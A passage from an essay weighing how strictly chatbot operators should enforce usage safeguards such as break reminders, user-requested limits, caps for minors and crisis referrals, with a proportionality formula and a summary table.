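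The argument from autonomy also has limited force against a timer that keeps running when the user opens a new chat, since a reminder that an adult can dismiss with a tap hardly restricts them. Operators could let adults who never want the reminder turn it off, which respects their decision better than making them evade the timer every three hours. Some people who need the reminder would turn it off too, and an operator that accepts the argument from autonomy has to accept that.

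Respect for user autonomy doesn't justify an operator's narrow definition of the count, such as counting each chat separately so that reminders seldom appear. A user who restarts the count has made a choice, even if it is a poor one, but here the user hasn't chosen anything and may not know that a reminder was due.

### If the same adult had asked for a limit

Suppose the same person had asked the operator on Sunday afternoon to block the chatbot after 1 a.m. If they get past the block on Tuesday night by opening a new chat, the tool has failed to do the one thing they wanted. Odysseus knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders to untie him.

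When the person asked for a block on Sunday, they could consider the whole week, including how they would feel at work after another night without sleep. They asked because they expected to change their mind at 2 a.m., so enforcing the limit strictly carries out their own decision. They also agreed to the usage counting this requires, which makes a privacy objection much weaker.

But it isn't obvious that Sunday's decision should always prevail. Odysseus' crew knew the danger would end once the ship passed the Sirens, but the operator doesn't know whether the user is giving in to a habit or has just heard that their father has died. The operator could let people loosen a limit after a delay they chose in advance, perhaps an hour, and keep crisis help available throughout. On an ordinary night, many people would fall asleep before the delay ended and so wouldn't loosen the limit.

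Some users seem to want help limiting their chatbot use. Teenagers in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) asked peers online for advice on quitting or cutting down, and the paper suggests personalised limits and usage tracking. Claude users can set themselves a break reminder, which suits someone who wants a nudge, but a person who wants to be stopped needs a different setting.

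### If the user is 15, or in crisis

A 15-year-old at 2 a.m. has a weaker claim than an adult to decide alone whether to keep chatting. Children are less able to weigh tonight's comfort against months of lost sleep, and the adults responsible for them can reasonably set a limit. Because the child never agreed to the limit, they have a strong motive to get around it, so a limit they can evade by starting a new chat is close to useless. A 17-year-old has a better claim than a 12-year-old to privacy and to making some mistakes, which is a reason to relax limits with age.

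Protecting children is a good reason to set limits, but it doesn't make a particular limit effective. China enforced its gaming limits with real-name login, yet researchers found no evidence that the limits reduced heavy play. Before asking every user for an identity document to enforce a chatbot cap, a government should want evidence that the cap improves sleep, mood or something else that matters.

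For an adult in a suicidal crisis, the argument for protection is just as strong, but it supports a different safeguard. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) studied people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis and warns against too much optimism about this use, especially for those with few alternatives. Its aim is to keep human care available and prevent the chatbot from becoming the only place they go for help, not to limit their access to the chatbot.

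By that reasoning, the operator should make sure that a referral to crisis services still appears if the user starts a new chat, and should leave the conversation open while the user considers it. Illinois' proposed 24-hour lockout would instead close the conversation, which might push someone towards a crisis line or leave them with nobody to talk to. Choosing the wrong approach could lead to a death, and no trial appears to have compared the two.

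There is some indirect evidence that cutting people off can harm them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites analyses of Reddit posts after two updates that changed users' experience of their companion chatbots. Sadness and signs of worsening mental health increased, mostly among people who saw the update as losing someone they were attached to. A lockout is temporary, and people who post on Reddit may not be typical, but the posts are a reason for caution.

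### What strict counting costs

A counter that doesn't reset when a user starts a new chat will also affect people who use chatbots for work. A programmer who uses a chatbot for nine hours would get three reminders under an account-wide three-hour rule, and might get none if each chat counted separately. Dismissing a reminder with one tap every three hours is a small nuisance, but reaching a hard cap while working to a deadline is a serious one.

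Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested much more frequent obstacles with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One design showed the chatbot's reply for only 15 seconds at a time, and another required prompts of at least 20 words. All six designs increased workload and took people longer, but they also made people feel the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero had rejected designs with long waits because these seemed disproportionate to a short exchange, though they thought such waits might suit a tool meant to discourage use.

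Counting time across an account's chats may need no extra data, but linking a person's accounts reduces privacy for every user, including those who have never tried to avoid a reminder.

Users may also leave. The Norwegian players stayed through 15-minute breaks, which suggests that a short interruption doesn't drive many people away, but a day-long lockout might. Suppose a stricter limit makes 100 people stop for the night but sends five to a service with no limits or crisis referrals. The limit could still do more harm than good if those five are the ones in most distress.

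### A proportionality test

Closing a gap is worthwhile if

$$n \times b > c$$

where $n$ is the number of additional times the safeguard takes effect, $b$ is its average benefit on those occasions, and $c$ is the total cost of closing the gap. Nobody can fill in these numbers yet, but the formula helps with two common mistakes. One is to estimate $b$ from ordinary users, when the people who avoid a safeguard may respond to it differently. The other is to assume that $b$ is positive. If "not human" reminders make isolated users feel worse, showing them more often does harm even if it costs nothing.

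A reasonable working rule is to make safeguards harder to evade when their actions are stronger or the users are more vulnerable. Stronger actions also do more damage when they are wrong, so a hard limit needs a good justification in the first place. If a two-hour cap isn't worth enforcing, the operator should replace it with a reminder, because an easily evaded cap binds only people who are honest or don't know the trick.

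| User and safeguard | Resistance that seems justified |
|---|---|
| Adult, dismissible break reminder | Count across chats on the account and offer an off switch; don't try to link accounts |
| Adult, repeated "not human" notice | Little beyond what the law requires, until trials show that repetition helps |
| Adult, limit they asked for | Hold across chats and devices, and loosen only after the delay they chose |
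| Minor, daily cap | Count across the account and act on clear signs of age; require identity documents only with good evidence that the cap helps |
| Person in crisis, referral to help | Keep the referral active across chats, whatever the timer shows |
| Person in crisis, lockout | Hard to justify without evidence that cutting off the conversation is safer |

Vulnerability is the difficult part of this rule, because an operator has to learn about users to know who is vulnerable. It can act on what users tell it directly, such as that they are 13 or want to die. Searching everyone's chats for subtler signs of loneliness would need a much stronger justification, especially if the only result is a pop-up.

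For the adult at 2 a.m., the time count should therefore continue in the new chat. The reminder should show that they have been talking since 23:00, and they should be able to dismiss it. If they open a second account to avoid the reminder, the operator shouldn't try to stop them. But if they write in the new chat that they can't face the morning, the chatbot should refer them to crisis help at once.
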